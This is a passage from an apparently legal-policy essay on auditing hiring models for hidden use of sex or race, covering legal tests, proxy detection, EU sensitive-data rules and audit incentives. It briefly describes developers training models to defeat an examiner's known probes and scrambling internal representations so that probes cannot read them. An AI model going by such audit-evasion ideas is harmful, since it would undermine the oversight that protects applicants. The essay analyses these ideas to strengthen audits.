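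The rule fits the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII and state laws such as New Jersey's. Claimants could use New York's published selection rates for the first step of a claim. Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases, so enforcement now depends on private claimants and the states. In Europe, the rule cannot by itself establish direct discrimination. Weerts and colleagues point out that comparing group statistics, the most common way to assess a model's fairness, does not show why anyone was treated as they were.

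### Five models under the four rules

The four banks and a network trained towards parity show where the rules give different results. The last row uses the networks trained on photographs that Lohaus and colleagues studied, with sex as the protected attribute.

| Model | Recovery rule | Effect rule | Justification rule | Outcome rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use of race | Fails | Fails: all 200 decisions change | Fails | Fails: 100 approvals against 0 |
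| Postcode in place of race | Fails | Fails: all 200 change | Fails | Fails: 100 against 0 |
| Postcode unrelated to race | Fails: postcode reveals race | Passes | Passes | Passes: 50 against 50 |
| Masked proxy use | Fails | Fails: all 200 change | Fails: no good reason to refuse keen Black applicants | Passes on approvals |
| Parity-trained network | Fails: a probe reads sex with up to 98% accuracy | Fails: up to 30% of decisions change | Depends on why the groups' scores differed | Passes |

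Only the effect and justification rules pass the bank that sorts by suburb and fail the masking bank. To pass the first bank correctly, the examiner has to swap one suburb for the other. Moving an applicant from the White suburb to a randomly chosen Black postcode would reverse the decision half the time, because one of the two Black postcodes is in the city. The outcome rule could also fail the masking bank if the examiner counted loans that people wanted instead of approvals.

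The rules differ most on the parity-trained network. Nobody would ever inspect its internals under the outcome rule, while the effect rule would bar an employer from using it even to correct a known injustice.

### Use that the examiner misses

The effect and justification rules work only if the examiner detects that a model uses a protected attribute. Suppose that 20 of 100 hiring models use sex, and that a test catches 85 per cent of them and never fails a model that does not use it. The test fails 17 models and passes 83, three of which use sex. A pass therefore lowers the chance that a model uses sex from 20 per cent to under 4 per cent, but does not rule it out.

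Arcuschin and colleagues caught 85 per cent of planted biases from outside, but nobody had hidden those biases from their test. A developer that knows which probe or edit the examiner will use can train the model to defeat it. Regulators should therefore use several kinds of test and keep some secret. For example, a search through a program's steps may miss the rewritten version of the masking bank's rule, but swapping postcodes would expose it.

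Averages can hide a strong proxy as well. Weerts and colleagues measured the association between relationship status and sex in the public income data that Datta and colleagues used, and got 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is low because many people in the data are neither husbands nor wives. An examiner who flagged only scores of at least 0.5 would have missed the clearest proxy in the data.

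Weerts and colleagues offer their method as a way to find warning signs, not to clear a model. An audit certificate shouldn't claim to clear a model either. It could instead state the smallest effect the test would probably have found and how many planted biases of that size it caught.

### Sensitive data

European data protection law specially protects data on race, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex. An examiner can therefore test for the sex-based deduction from Ana's score more easily than for one based on ethnicity. The AI Act originally addressed this clash between data protection and discrimination law by letting developers of high-risk systems process specially protected data to correct bias (van Bekkum, 2024, *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*). The 2026 amendment moved that permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to companies that use high-risk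 systems, and to developers and users of other AI.

The permission applies only where the processing is strictly necessary, and three of its conditions matter especially to an internal audit. A company may not use real sensitive data if synthetic or anonymised data would suffice. It may not let other parties access the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

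The first condition is less of an obstacle to looking inside models than it seems, because the edits that Karvonen and Marks derived from invented applications worked on real CVs. An examiner can also test for an effect by swapping details in invented CVs. The outcome rule needs more sensitive information, because comparing selection rates by ethnicity requires knowing or estimating the ethnicity of real applicants. However, invented CVs may miss the combinations of hobbies, verbs and career gaps from which a model infers sex or ethnicity in real ones. A company that could show this would have a good argument for using real data.

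The ban on access by other parties is a bigger problem because, read literally, it would keep the data from an independent examiner. The company could run the examiner's software itself and hand over the results, but the examiner would have to trust the company to do so honestly. Deleting the data creates a similar problem for an applicant who sues two years later. The company must keep a record of why it needed the data, but the applicant's expert could not repeat the test on the same people.

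### Access to the model

An outsider can apply part of the effect rule without seeing activations. Kim and Eisler propose lawsuits by testers, which would rely on this. The Supreme Court has allowed such suits in housing cases since 1982. This approach would work for an applicant whose CV states a disability, but not for Ana, whose CV only hints at her sex.

An employer may be no more able than an outsider to inspect a model's internals. Many companies rent a model from a developer and see only its outputs. Karvonen and Marks edited activations only in open models, whose weights anyone can download. Employers cannot prove on their own what happens inside a rented model, so the duty to test has to apply to the developer too.

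Under the European Union regulation, if a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original developer has to provide "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation", unless it has clearly specified that nobody should make that change. In Colorado, a developer has to give its customers the information they need for their notices, but it may withhold trade secrets if it tells them it is doing so.

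Trade secrets need not prevent an audit. An examiner could send the developer's computers applications and instructions for edits, and get back scores without holding the weights. The examiner would also need to confirm that the model being tested is the one that scored Ana. Colorado requires developers to keep version identifiers and changelogs for at least three years, which would help, but it doesn't require them to keep old models. If a developer has deleted the model that scored her, the examiner can test only its successor.

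### Reasons not to look

A company can lose by testing, because it must remove or defend any deduction it finds. Colorado's law makes developers disclose "known" limitations and risks, which unintentionally rewards those that have never tested for bias and so have none to disclose. The new European permission to process sensitive data creates no obligation to test beyond the duties on developers of high-risk systems.

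The recovery rule would give developers a worse incentive, because they could pass by scrambling the representation of sex until no probe could read it, even if traces of it still affected decisions. Karvonen and Marks could reduce bias because the models represented race and sex in a form that was easy to find and change. By penalizing readable representations, the recovery rule would make such repairs harder.

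Disparate-impact law gives companies a reason to examine their models, because an employer whose model produces unequal results has to defend it. Kim and Eisler expect this to encourage employers to choose models they can explain. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, calls it one of the few legal incentives for checking that automated hiring tools work. In 2021 the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Burrows chaired until 2025, won relief for women whom a trucking company had turned away because of a test. Many of the women had already done the job successfully, and the company had no evidence that the test was related to the work. The masking bank does not face this incentive, because its results look equal.

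Lawmakers could encourage companies to test for internal use of protected attributes by letting courts treat a failure to test as evidence. California's employment rules already let a court consider that a company did no bias testing. Colorado's law gives both the developer of a tool and the company that uses it a reason to test. Courts there divide responsibility for discrimination between the two according to fault, and neither can generally use a contract to shift the cost of its share to the other.

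Lawmakers could also give companies time to fix what they find. Colorado already allows sixty days to correct a breach of its notice rules where correction is possible, but the attorney general can refuse this to a company that knowingly broke them. For discrimination, it would be better to give the sixty days to companies that found the problem through their own audit and reported it, and to deny them to companies that never tested. The delay should protect a company only from penalties, so an applicant who was discriminated against would still be entitled to have their application reconsidered.
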